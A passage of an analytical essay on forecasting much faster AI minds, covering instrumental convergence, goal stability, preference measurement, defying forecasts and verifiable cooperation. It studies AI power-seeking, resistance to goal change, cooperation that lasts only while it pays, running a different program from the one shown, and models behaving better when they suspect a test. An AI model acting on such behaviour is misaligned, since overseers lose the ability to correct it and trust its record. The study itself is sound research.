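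Lastly, she can look for means that would serve almost any final goal. A mind that runs on computers needs electricity whether it wants to prove theorems or count sand. Bostrom thinks this kind of prediction improves with intelligence, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. Speed should have the same effect, but only up to a point. A person could work out in an afternoon that a computer needs electricity, so a mind already ten times faster than a person would gain little here from being 1,000 times faster. Bostrom also cautions that we can predict only the means a superintelligence would seek, not how it would get them. It might secure its electricity in a way that has never occurred to anyone.

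Bostrom had taken prediction from design much further in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He argued that a superintelligence would have such advanced technology that the world would come to match its values. It would share its builders' values unless they made a serious mistake, and only a fairly small number of values seem likely to be influential when somebody builds the first one. Each value defines an end state with as much as possible of whatever that value favours. He called this the track hypothesis because events, once on a track towards one of these end states, would continue until they reached it. Predicting the distant future would then mainly require finding out what the builders care about.

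This is an outcome forecast on the largest possible scale, but Bostrom pointed out a gap in it. Someone who knew which value had won might still be unable to work out what maximises it. If the value were pleasure, she would have to know which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure. The hypothesis also assumes that no rival minds with other values can constrain the winner. It gives no dates either, and most people who want a forecast want to know about events long before any end state.

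### The argument for shared means

Bostrom lists five things that he expects agents with very different goals to pursue: their own survival, keeping their final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had proposed a similar list in 2008. Taking resources as the example, the argument for instrumental convergence goes roughly like this:

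1. An agent has a final goal that depends on the future.
2. For most final goals, in most situations, having more resources makes success more likely.
3. An agent has a reason to do whatever makes success more likely.
4. So most agents have a reason to get more resources.
5. An intelligent agent notices such reasons and acts on them, unless it has better reasons not to.
6. So most intelligent agents will probably try to get more resources.

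Bostrom qualifies several of these steps. An agent with good advisers may not need to become cleverer, and some agents come to need less intelligence. The larva of a sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain. An agent may also decide that resources aren't worth pursuing if they are hard to get or if its rivals are equally powerful.

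His examples are most persuasive for a superintelligence with no rivals. He argues that even if its only goal were to make 32 paperclips, it could keep acquiring resources forever, because it could use them to recheck the count. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but would still be worth making if it had no downside and the agent had nothing better to do.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument about resources into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, and some actions use up resources while others produce them. The agent's utility is a sum over the final states of the regions:

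*U*(*s*) = Σ *Uᵢ*(*sᵢ*).

They use the term "cheap lunch" for a series of actions in a region that pays for itself, such as building solar panels that return more energy than they took to make. Let *u* be the best result the agent can get in all the other regions without any resources from region *i*, and let Δ*uᵢ* be the most that anything in region *i* could matter to it. Suppose a cheap lunch in region *i* would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere that is worth more than

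*u* + Δ*uᵢ*.

Then every optimal strategy takes resources from region *i*. If the agent is indifferent to the region, Δ*uᵢ* is zero and any gain elsewhere is enough.

They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit from 0 to 1. Suppose there are two regions of four bits. People live in the first, which reads 1010, and the agent cares only about the number of 1s in the second, which reads 0000. If it left the people's region alone, it would have to burn two bits in the second region to flip the other two, ending up with two 1s. If it burned all four of the people's bits instead, it would get four. Caring about the first region wouldn't necessarily help the people there. An agent that also valued 1s in that region would leave at most one 0 in it, so the pattern 1010 wouldn't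 survive.

An observer of this universe can predict that the people's bits will be gone without knowing which one the agent will burn first.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge limits in their model. Their agent always finds the best strategy, which they describe as close to assuming that it knows everything. A real agent has to discover that taking the resources would help it achieve its goals. The model also keeps the agent separate from its environment, so it can represent self-preservation and improvements to the agent's thinking only crudely. A faster mind comes closer to the theorem's ideal agent, but the theorem doesn't establish how close it must come for the forecast to hold.

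### If the desires are random

The theorem applies when extra resources are worth more to the agent than anything it gives up for them. How often this is true depends on what the agent wants. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what to expect if we know nothing about what the agent wants. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are drawn at random. She assigns a value to each possible history of the world. The expected value is the same for every history, and knowing how much she values one doesn't help us predict how much she values the others.

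For any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. If her options are to seize a power station or knit a scarf, an observer should give each a probability of 50%.

With more than two options, Gallow finds that some become likelier than others. Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance. If the possible results of an act have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and her desires follow bell curves of the same shape, the spread of values that the act might have for her is proportional to

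√(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …).

An act with one certain result has a spread of 1, while an act with four equally likely results has a spread of 0.5 because its value to her is the average of four random values. The second act is therefore less likely to be extremely good or extremely bad. An act has to be extremely good to be her favourite out of many.

She also tends to keep her options open. Suppose she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes in all and their values are random, today's has a 10% chance of being the best, so there is a 90% chance that she will wait.

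She also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she will later choose between prizes *a* and *b*, and changing her desires now would make her choose *a*. She might care about the change itself as well as the prize, so there are three possible results: *a* with new desires, *a* with her present ones, and *b* with her present ones. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep her present desires two times out of three.

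Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival, better thinking, technology or resources. Keeping options open can even conflict with survival. Suppose Sia can make a safe choice that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette that leads to a further choice if she survives. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe choice, so she will probably play. Gallow also points out that a tendency towards an act doesn't make the act likely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

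One critic replied that his main result compares the wrong things, and that his simplest models leave out the most relevant acts, those that put an agent in a better position to act later. Suppose Sia has 100 complete plans, and 99 of them begin with improving her technology. She may be equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, but if every plan is equally likely to be the best, there is a 99% chance that the best one begins with technology, which is all that instrumental convergence requires.

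Gallow accepted that the number of plans creates a tendency in this direction, but answered that plans to gain power also leave more to chance, which counts against them. He said he didn't know which effect would be larger. The critic seems to be right that we learn little from comparing complete plans, and Gallow's own example with the prizes works as the critic describes. But whether most good plans begin with technology depends on the situation, so a forecaster has to study it and can't derive the answer from Sia's rationality alone.

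The random draw is also an odd way to model desires. A mind that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like one with a million and one, but knowing how much Sia likes the first doesn't help us predict how much she likes the second. Real minds get their goals from evolution, design or training. The result therefore mainly shows what follows if we know nothing about a mind's goals, and people who build or observe a mind usually know something about them.

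Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also starts from random goals but is more sympathetic to the thesis. He argues that power, roughly the ability to get valuable results later, is useful for most goals. But he also proves that no such widely useful means can rank all of an agent's options. For example, suppose one job would let a mind choose later between running a railway and an airline, and another would let it choose between running a hospital and a school. Neither job gives it more power for every possible goal, so an observer who doesn't know its goal can't say which it will take. If a third job let it choose among all four, it would have no reason to prefer either of the other jobs unless it cared about something besides what it ends up running.

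He concludes that the thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since a mind with that power could achieve any goal. So forecasts based on means that serve many goals are weakest for everyday decisions, where an observer could check them against a long record, and strongest for a situation nobody has observed.

### From useful to pursued

An agent doesn't pursue everything that would be useful to it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow, but he doesn't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad (2026) writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money would help with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. Thorstad separates the claim that power would help with a wide range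 of goals from the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents will pursue it. Defenders of the instrumental convergence thesis often assume or argue that the second follows from the first. Thorstad thinks the argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, that these agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Agents can want some power without going that far, since people want money but hardly any of them want to rule the world.

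In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin objects to an earlier step in the argument, from an agent's goals to its reasons. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of its goals. On a natural account, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires something to compare the act with. Sharadin rejects several fixed standards and argues that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative.

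In his example, a man called Brett has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison, almost whatever his goals are. That is a reason to avoid Brett only if he is likely to face that choice. Similarly, almost any goal gives a superintelligence a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources rather than none. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate amounts would be much more worrying, but many goals don't provide one. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with a dollar as with a million dollars.

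One reply, suggested by Bostrom's paperclip example, is that extra money makes even buying gum slightly more likely to succeed, since a millionaire could pay the owner of a closed shop to open it. But getting the million takes time, and for someone who wants gum now, the delay would hurt their chances more than the money could help. The reply works only if the extra resources take almost no time or effort to get.

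Speed makes some things easier for a mind, such as planning how to earn a million dollars, but not everything. As Gallow says, a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that an action has few drawbacks for an agent already assumes something about its desires. If a mind values honesty, lying is just as undesirable to it even if it can think of the lie in a millisecond.

Some means are useful for many different goals, so a forecaster can make a modest prediction about a mind that runs a railway without knowing everything it wants. It will probably keep its computers supplied with electricity, because this takes few resources and conflicts with few goals. But the forecaster can't predict whether it would take over the national grid to make that supply more certain without knowing what else it wants.

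A mind with a stable goal may still stop behaving well if good behaviour is only a means to that goal. Bostrom describes a superintelligence that wants to calculate the digits of pi and cooperates with people because this gets it more digits. If it ever expected to get more digits by destroying people, it would stop cooperating at once, with no change in its goal. People could rely on its long record of cooperation to predict its behaviour only while its incentives stayed the same.

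### Do goals stay the same?

Bostrom argues that agents have a reason to keep their final goals from changing, and he calls this goal-content integrity. A mind that wants punctual trains will probably get more of them if it still wants them next year, so it has a reason now to protect that goal. The argument applies only to final goals, and the mind will still change its instrumental goals all the time, for instance when it learns that a bridge is closed.

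He thinks that for software, keeping the goal may matter more than surviving. A program that can copy itself may not resist deletion if a copy with the same goal will continue its work. Advanced programs might also exchange memories and skills so freely that it would be hard to say where one ended and another began. A forecaster might then do better to track goals rather than individual minds.

He also lists situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. It might do so to win others' trust, or to please or frustrate others who care what its goals are. It might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or part of its goals might take up more storage than it is likely to be worth. A railway mind with detailed preferences about steam engines might delete them if it never expected to run one. People sometimes choose such changes too. A couple who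 don't particularly like children may decide to have one, knowing that they will come to love it for its own sake.

Goals can also drift without anyone choosing it, and here the speed ratio matters a great deal. A change in values that takes a person 30 years would take 11 days at 1,000 times human speed, 26 hours at 10,000 times and 16 minutes at a million times. Suppose a mind has a 1% chance of losing its final goal in each subjective year. At human speed, an observer can be 99% sure that it will have the same goal a year from now. At 1,000 times human speed, she can be 97% sure about tomorrow, but the chance that the goal survives a clock year is

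0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004%.

For her to be 90% sure that the mind will keep its goal through the next clock year, its chance of losing the goal would have to be about one in 10,000 per subjective year. No human has lived long enough to show that kind of stability.

These figures assume that drift depends on how much thinking a mind has done. If people's values change mainly because of what happens to them, a fast mind that has to wait for events in the outside world might drift no faster than a person. A language model whose weights stay fixed can't keep a change in its values from one task to the next unless the change is stored outside the weights, such as in notes it reads later.

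A mind that runs as a program and wants to keep its goals could also easily check them against a saved copy, which a person can't do. But if it compared itself only with last month's version, it might approve 1,000 small changes in a row that it would have rejected as one large change. And a mind that has already lost interest in its old goal has no reason of its own to restore it.

### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

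An observer who thinks she knows a mind's goal can test how much this helps her. Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure for this called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It follows Dennett's idea that a system has a goal to the extent that we can predict it by assuming that it does. MEG takes a possible goal and considers agents that pursue it more or less reliably but are otherwise as random as possible, which leads to the noisy-choice formula from earlier sections. It then finds the one that best fits the system's behaviour and measures how much better this agent predicts the behaviour than random guessing would:

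MEG = E[log P(act | goal) − log P(act | random)].

Suppose a mouse comes to a fork with cheese on a randomly chosen side. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, assuming that it wants cheese removes all uncertainty about which way it will turn, and its score is 1 bit. If it goes to the cheese 90% of the time, the score is 0.53 bits. At 50%, the score is 0 because the assumption doesn't help predict the turn.

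A mouse that always turns left also scores 0 for cheese, although anyone could predict it. It would score a full bit for the goal of being on the left. If the cheese had always been on the left, the two goals would have scored the same, so the observer has to move the cheese to tell them apart. Similarly, if a fast mind has always had a reason to cooperate, an observer can't tell from its behaviour whether it values cooperation for its own sake.

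Like inverse planning, MEG requires the observer to know which acts would serve the goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested it in small grid worlds, where a computer can work out which acts those are. An observer may give a much faster mind a lower score than it deserves, because she doesn't recognise its best acts as good ones. A low score can also come from real inconsistency, such as the errors that Hägele and colleagues found in models that reasoned for longer.

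### Do language models have coherent preferences?

Some of the most direct evidence about the goals of existing AI systems comes from asking them. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had language models choose between many pairs of outcomes described in a sentence or so. They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. In their model, each outcome *x* has an average utility *μₓ* and some random variation *σₓ*, and the probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

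Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and both variations are 0.5, for example, the model should choose the better outcome 92% of the time.

The more capable the language model, the better a single set of utilities explained its choices. Capable models were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. A forecaster could therefore estimate a model's utilities from its choices between some pairs of options and predict its choices between others. Nobody had intended some of the preferences, such as valuing the lives of people in some countries more than in others. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their values, which is consistent with goal-content integrity.

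These are answers to questions, however, and a model that must choose between two outcomes will name one even if it has no real preference. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested the cultural preferences that language models express and found them highly unstable when the format of the questions changed. A forecaster needs preferences that stay the same when the wording changes and, above all, when the model goes from answering questions to acting.

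Thorstad uses similar evidence to reach a more optimistic conclusion. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said it would not, and explained that its goal would be to save lives. This shows that the model understands what people mean by such an instruction, which simpler systems did not, but it is weak evidence about what the model would do if it had laboratories and a deadline.

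### Published specifications as forecasts

Several developers now publish how they intend their models to behave. OpenAI has a *Model Spec*, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. Anyone can use these documents to try to predict a model's behaviour from its design before it is released. For example, a reader can predict that Claude will refuse to help somebody make a biological weapon.

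Such a document can give a model rules or leave decisions to its judgement. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 explains that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but can lead to bad results in unforeseen situations. Anthropic relies mostly on judgement and adds a few absolute prohibitions.

The choice between rules and judgement matters more for a fast mind. If a mind keeps to a rule against some act, an observer can predict that it won't commit that act, however long it thinks. If the mind instead judges what is best, the observer has to work out what good judgement would recommend, and the mind may have done 2.7 years of thinking about that since yesterday. Judgement may well lead to better decisions, but they will be harder to predict.

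In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues looked for cases where specifications are a poor guide to what models will do. They generated many requests that force a model to choose between two values, such as a business's profits and fairness to its customers, and gave them to 12 leading models. The models' responses differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases. The researchers also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification and found that frequent violations were 5 to 13 times as common in the cases where models disagreed most. In some of these cases, the specification was ambiguous or its principles conflicted, so a careful human reader couldn't have made a clear prediction from it either.

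Even a clearly specified goal may not be the one that training produces. Thorstad describes a simple agent that was supposed to learn to open chests with keys. It learned to value the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Someone who predicted its behaviour from its designers' intentions would have been wrong. Thorstad thinks such errors become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations, since any current language model can explain why ignoring the chests would be a mistake.

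A model that can explain an instruction may still not follow it, though. The agent that collected keys would have seemed to share its designers' goal wherever keys were scarce, so an observer who wants to rely on a specification should also test the model in situations unlike its training.

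## What happens when the faster mind takes the prediction into account?

Unlike the weather, a mind can find out what people expect it to do and act on that knowledge. It may do something else if it gains by surprising them. But if it gains by having their trust, it may even try to prove in advance that it will do exactly what they expect, and then do it.

### Defying a forecast

Even a system with very little intelligence can act contrary to a forecast it receives. For example, a box could flash a red light whenever someone types "green" and a green light whenever someone types "red". Nobody could type in a correct forecast of its next flash, but anyone who knows how the box works could predict its response to each message.

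The obvious solution is to keep the forecast secret. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that this doesn't always help, because a mind that knows what the forecaster knows can work out the forecast for itself. His argument has three conditions:

1. The mind chooses rationally among two or more options.
2. It cares more about proving the forecaster wrong than about which option it gets.
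3. It knows all the information the forecaster is using, including any general laws, and has time to work out what follows from it before choosing.

If this information implied that the mind would take a particular option, the mind would work that out and take a different one. The information therefore can't lead to a true forecast of the choice.

How often the second condition holds depends on what is at stake. Suppose a mind that runs a railway can save each passenger three minutes with one timetable or two minutes with another. If surprising the forecaster is worth more to it than one minute per passenger, it will choose the worse timetable when she predicts the better one. If surprising her is worth only half a minute per passenger, it will choose the better timetable anyway, so she can tell it her forecast and still be right. Scriven thought that people often value surprise this highly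 in cards, business, love and war.

One reply is that we can predict a defiant mind, because it will always do the opposite of what the forecaster expects. Scriven answers that this tells us little if there are many options, since it rules out only one of them. He accepts that vague forecasts still work. For example, a forecaster can be confident that the mind won't choose option 37 out of 100. He also points out that a mind can't defy everybody. If it can only turn left or right, and two forecasters make opposite predictions, one of them will be correct.

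Forecasts of outcomes are also more reliable than forecasts of specific acts when the mind knows what was predicted. A mind that runs a railway and enjoys surprising people might send the 8:15 to an unexpected platform. But it wouldn't strand the passengers just to falsify a forecast that they will get home, unless it cared more about surprise than about the passengers.

### Who has time to finish?

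In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosopher David Lewis and his co-author Jane Shelby Richardson argued that Scriven had assumed, without noticing, that both sides can finish their calculations. If the forecaster runs out of time, her failure shows only that she was too slow, while a mind that runs out of time never learns which prediction to defy. How much each has to calculate depends on how much the other calculates, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that both can ever have enough time.

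For example, suppose the forecaster and the faster mind can each predict the other only by retracing all of its steps. If the forecaster's calculation takes 1,000 steps, the mind needs those 1,000 and at least one more to do something other than what was predicted. To predict that choice, the forecaster would need more than 1,001 steps, and the mind would then need even more. Each calculation would have to be longer than the other, which is impossible.

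If only the forecaster finishes her calculation, she is right, but if only the mind finishes, she has to guess. Scriven could instead suppose that the mind postpones its choice until it has worked out the forecast, however long that takes. Lewis and Richardson reply that the forecaster could then have unlimited time too, and neither would ever stop calculating. They conclude that for any forecaster there could be a mind she can't predict, but no mind is unpredictable to every possible forecaster.

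The contest therefore usually favours the faster side. If a person spends an hour on a forecast, a mind that thinks 1,000 times faster can repeat her reasoning in 3.6 seconds and then do something other than what she predicted. Speed alone is enough for this, because the mind only has to retrace human reasoning. The faster mind also has the advantage when the person is the one trying to be unpredictable. If it knows enough about her, it could work out her choice, including her attempts to guess its forecast, before she has finished thinking.

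Starting early doesn't help the slower forecaster the way it would if the faster mind ignored her forecast. If she finishes her forecast on Monday and the mind acts on Friday, it can repeat her calculation on Friday morning before acting.

The predictor can stop the faster mind from taking her forecast into account by keeping secret the information behind it. Sealing the forecast in an envelope doesn't help if the mind has read the same records and knows how she reasons, because it can work out the forecast itself. But the forecast may be safe if it depends on a conversation the mind doesn't know she overheard, since thinking faster doesn't give the mind that information. Scriven adds that she should wait to use such knowledge until there is a lot to gain, because acting on it may reveal that she has it.

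### Forecasts that stay true when everyone knows them

Some forecasts can be public and still come true. Scriven discusses a result by Herbert Simon about elections, in which a pollster allows for the effect of publishing the forecast. Suppose that if he publishes a forecast of *p*% for a candidate, her actual share of the vote will be

66 − *p*/5.

If he publishes 60%, she gets 54%, and he is wrong. If he publishes 55%, she gets 55%.

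This doesn't work if voters react too abruptly. Suppose 52% of voters support the candidate, but 5% of all voters are supporters who will desert her as soon as a forecast shows her winning. If the pollster predicts she will win, she gets 47% and loses, but if he predicts she will lose, she gets 52% and wins. Scriven also warns that one defiant person with enough money to repeat the poll could spoil an exact forecast. A fast mind with a vote could do the same if it had access to the data.

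A published forecast is more likely to come true when the mind has a reason to fulfil it. If passengers plan their mornings around a forecast that the 8:15 will leave on time, a mind that wants to serve them has an extra reason to send it on time.

### Choosing at random

A mind that can't work out someone's forecast can still be unpredictable by choosing at random. The standard example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a pound from the other if the coins match and loses a pound if they don't. If the player who wants them to differ shows heads 60% of the time, the other can always show heads and win an average of 20 pence per round. If she instead chooses at random, with heads and tails equally likely, her opponent can't make a profit on average.

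This protects slow players as well as fast ones. A person who tosses a fair coin each round will break even on average against a mind a million times faster, because nobody forecasting her moves can do better than giving heads a 50% chance every time.

A mind gains more from choosing at random when it has more options. If it chooses among *n* options with equal probability, a forecaster who has to name one is right only 1/*n* of the time. Scriven gives a Cold War example in which an attacker chooses between two cities, and the defender puts all its missile defences around one of them. If the defences stop 75% of attacks on the city they protect, the defender has a 37.5% chance of stopping an attack. If the attacker adds three more cities, this falls to 15%. The attacker may benefit even if the new targets are worth less to it. A fast mind has more time to think of extra options.

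Playing matching pennies perfectly for *n* rounds takes *n* random coin tosses. Budinich and Fortnow (2011) showed in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* that if a player has fewer than 900 tosses for 1,000 rounds, an opponent with unlimited computing power can win an average of at least a tenth of a pound per round. The opponent lists every sequence of moves that her tosses could produce, crosses out those that don't fit her play so far, and bets on the next move that appears in most of the remaining sequences.

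No real computer could make this list, since 900 tosses can come out in 2⁹⁰⁰ ways. A player whose opponent has limited computing power may therefore need far fewer tosses, because she can use a program that turns a short random string into a long sequence that only looks random. Budinich and Fortnow show that this works if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes seems to be an example, because it is much easier than recovering the primes from their product, but nobody has proved that any one-way function exists.

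*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extended these results to every two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Players need much less randomness in some games where their interests aren't completely opposed. If, for each player, there is an equilibrium that gives them more than the minimum the others could hold them to, a fixed number of random bits can be enough however many rounds they play.

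Extra computing power can partly replace randomness. In another of Budinich and Fortnow's results, one player can compute for longer than her opponent. Her moves only have to look random to that opponent, so the number of random bits she needs grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. For a million rounds, she needs about 20 bits multiplied by a constant that depends on how much her opponent can compute. The result relies on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. If they are true, a fast mind could follow a definite rule that a slower observer couldn't tell from coin tosses, even with a long record of its moves.

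### How much stronger must a player be?

If neither player randomizes its moves each round, the stronger one might learn to predict the other. Game theorists have studied how much stronger it has to be using games in which a simple machine with a fixed number of states plays for each side. The machine's current state determines its move, and its next state depends on the opponent's move. A player can choose a machine at random before the game, but the machine uses no randomness.

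Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a machine with many more states than its opponent may gain almost nothing from them. If one machine has *n* states and the other has *n*² or *n*³, then as *n* grows, the average result approaches that of a single round, which in matching pennies is breaking even.

*Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) found that to predict nearly every move in matching pennies, the stronger player needs exponentially more states than its opponent, about 2*ᵏ* against *k*. Guaranteeing this in every game where each player has three possible moves takes about 3*ᵏ* states. The stronger player's success does not jump suddenly at the threshold, because a player with slightly fewer states still wins nearly all the time.

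Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, studied the same game under another name. He asked how many states a single machine needs to win all but a finite number of rounds against any machine with *n* states. An older method tests every possible opponent, and there are about 10²⁴ machines with ten states. Makarov saw that the stronger player only needs to know what its opponent does while the opponent keeps losing. Ten-state machines can produce at most 20,480 such patterns. He proved that about 2*ⁿ* states are necessary, and that this number multiplied by a power of *n* is enough.

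His proof also suggests why the number is so large. Suppose the weaker machine repeats a secret list of 100 heads and tails. It needs 100 states, one for each place in the list. A machine that can beat every such opponent must be able to settle into a winning response to any of the possible lists, which takes about 2¹⁰⁰ states, or more than 10³⁰.

Counting states makes the gap sound larger than it is. A notebook with room for 100 heads and tails can be in 2¹⁰⁰ different states, so anybody with a pencil could learn the list and start winning. A slow player therefore shouldn't rely on these theorems to protect a fixed habit from a mind with an ordinary computer's memory. But an observer would struggle to learn a fast mind's pattern if it was too long for her to record.

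The theorems are about memory. Speed helps less in this kind of game because the stronger player learns about its opponent only from the opponent's moves, and it has to wait for those however fast it thinks. Neyman and Spencer leave open how many rounds the stronger player needs.

### When it pays to be predictable

A player in matching pennies gains nothing by revealing her next move, but a buyer may gain a lot, because a supplier who expects her to pay will ship the goods first. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always earns a player one more point than cooperating, whatever the other does, so two players who can't trust each other end up with 1 point each instead of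 2.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered players who send computer programs to play for them, where each program can read the other's text. He proposed a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players send this program, they get 2 points each. If one player sends a different program instead, that player gets at most 1 point, so neither has a reason to switch.

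He called this a program equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only her own program. He also proved that in any game, such programs can support every possible result that gives each player at least the minimum the others could force on her. If one player's program is different, the other programs punish her. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* has a similar theorem for a model in which programs earn less the longer they compute.

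The test for identical programs fails easily, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. If a player adds an irrelevant comment to her program or writes it in another programming language, the two programs defect against each other. Critch's alternative, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds a proof within a certain length and defects otherwise.

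Two FairBots seem bound to defect, because each is waiting for proof that the other will cooperate. Critch reports that every one of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try this question got it wrong at first. In fact, they cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs. Roughly, this is why:

1. Let *p* be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. Anyone who reads the programs can prove that if *p* has a short enough proof, then *p* is true, since each program cooperates when it finds such a proof.
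3. According to Löb's theorem, if a system of mathematics can prove "if *p* is provable, then *p* is true", it can also prove *p*. Critch proved a version of this for proofs of limited length.
4. So *p* has a proof, and if the limit is high enough, both programs find it and cooperate.

The two programs don't need the same limit, as long as both limits are high enough. A fast mind and a much slower one could therefore cooperate in this way, even if the fast one can search through proofs a million times as long.

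### Could a slower party check a promise?

A slow party needs a rule for what to do when it can't finish checking. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares two such rules. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect may stop searching too early. If it looks only at proofs of up to ten characters, it will cooperate with a program that always defects, and get nothing. With a limit of a billion characters, it would find the proof and defect. A program that defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate can't be exploited this way at any limit, provided its proofs are sound. A slow party should therefore distrust by default, even though it will miss some good deals.

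She also doesn't need to find the proof herself. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it, so the fast mind could write the proof and give it to her. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters would fill about 200,000 pages. She would need nine months to read that many at two minutes a page without a break, but a fairly simple program could check each line for her.

Simulation may suit a slow party less well than proof. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, describes programs that predict each other by simulation. Each has a small chance of cooperating without simulating, so the process eventually stops. According to Critch and colleagues, he argues that this takes less computing than searching for proofs. But a person would take far too long to simulate a much faster mind, while a proof about its behaviour might be short however long the mind thinks.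 *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* adds that without a shared source of randomness, simulation can't achieve everything Tennenholtz's programs can.

A proof about a program is useful only if that program is the one that will act. A fast mind could show people a trustworthy program and run a different one, or run the trustworthy one and change it an hour later. The proof also has to cover the behavior people care about, which can be hard to define. Cooperating in a game with two moves is much easier to define exactly than running a railway fairly.

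Bostrom suggests that a mind could also win trust by adopting promise-keeping as a final goal and letting others verify that it has done so. It would then have a reason to keep a promise even when breaking it became profitable, and goal-content integrity would give it a reason to preserve the new goal. If minds could change their goals this easily and openly, they could enforce deals among themselves.

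Other fast minds might be able to verify that a mind would keep its promises even when breaking them would benefit it. People would find this much harder, because a mind that keeps promises only for its own benefit behaves the same way as long as honesty benefits it. A person would have to examine the mind's internal workings or test it in situations where cheating seemed to benefit it. Some language models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and some behave better when they suspect a test. Forecasts based on tests may therefore apply only when a model thinks it is being watched.

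A slower party might do better to check something simpler than the mind. For example, she could ask it to leave a deposit with a bank, which would pay her if the goods it promised didn't arrive. Then she would only have to trust the bank and understand the contract, though a much faster mind would have far more thinking time than she would to find a loophole.
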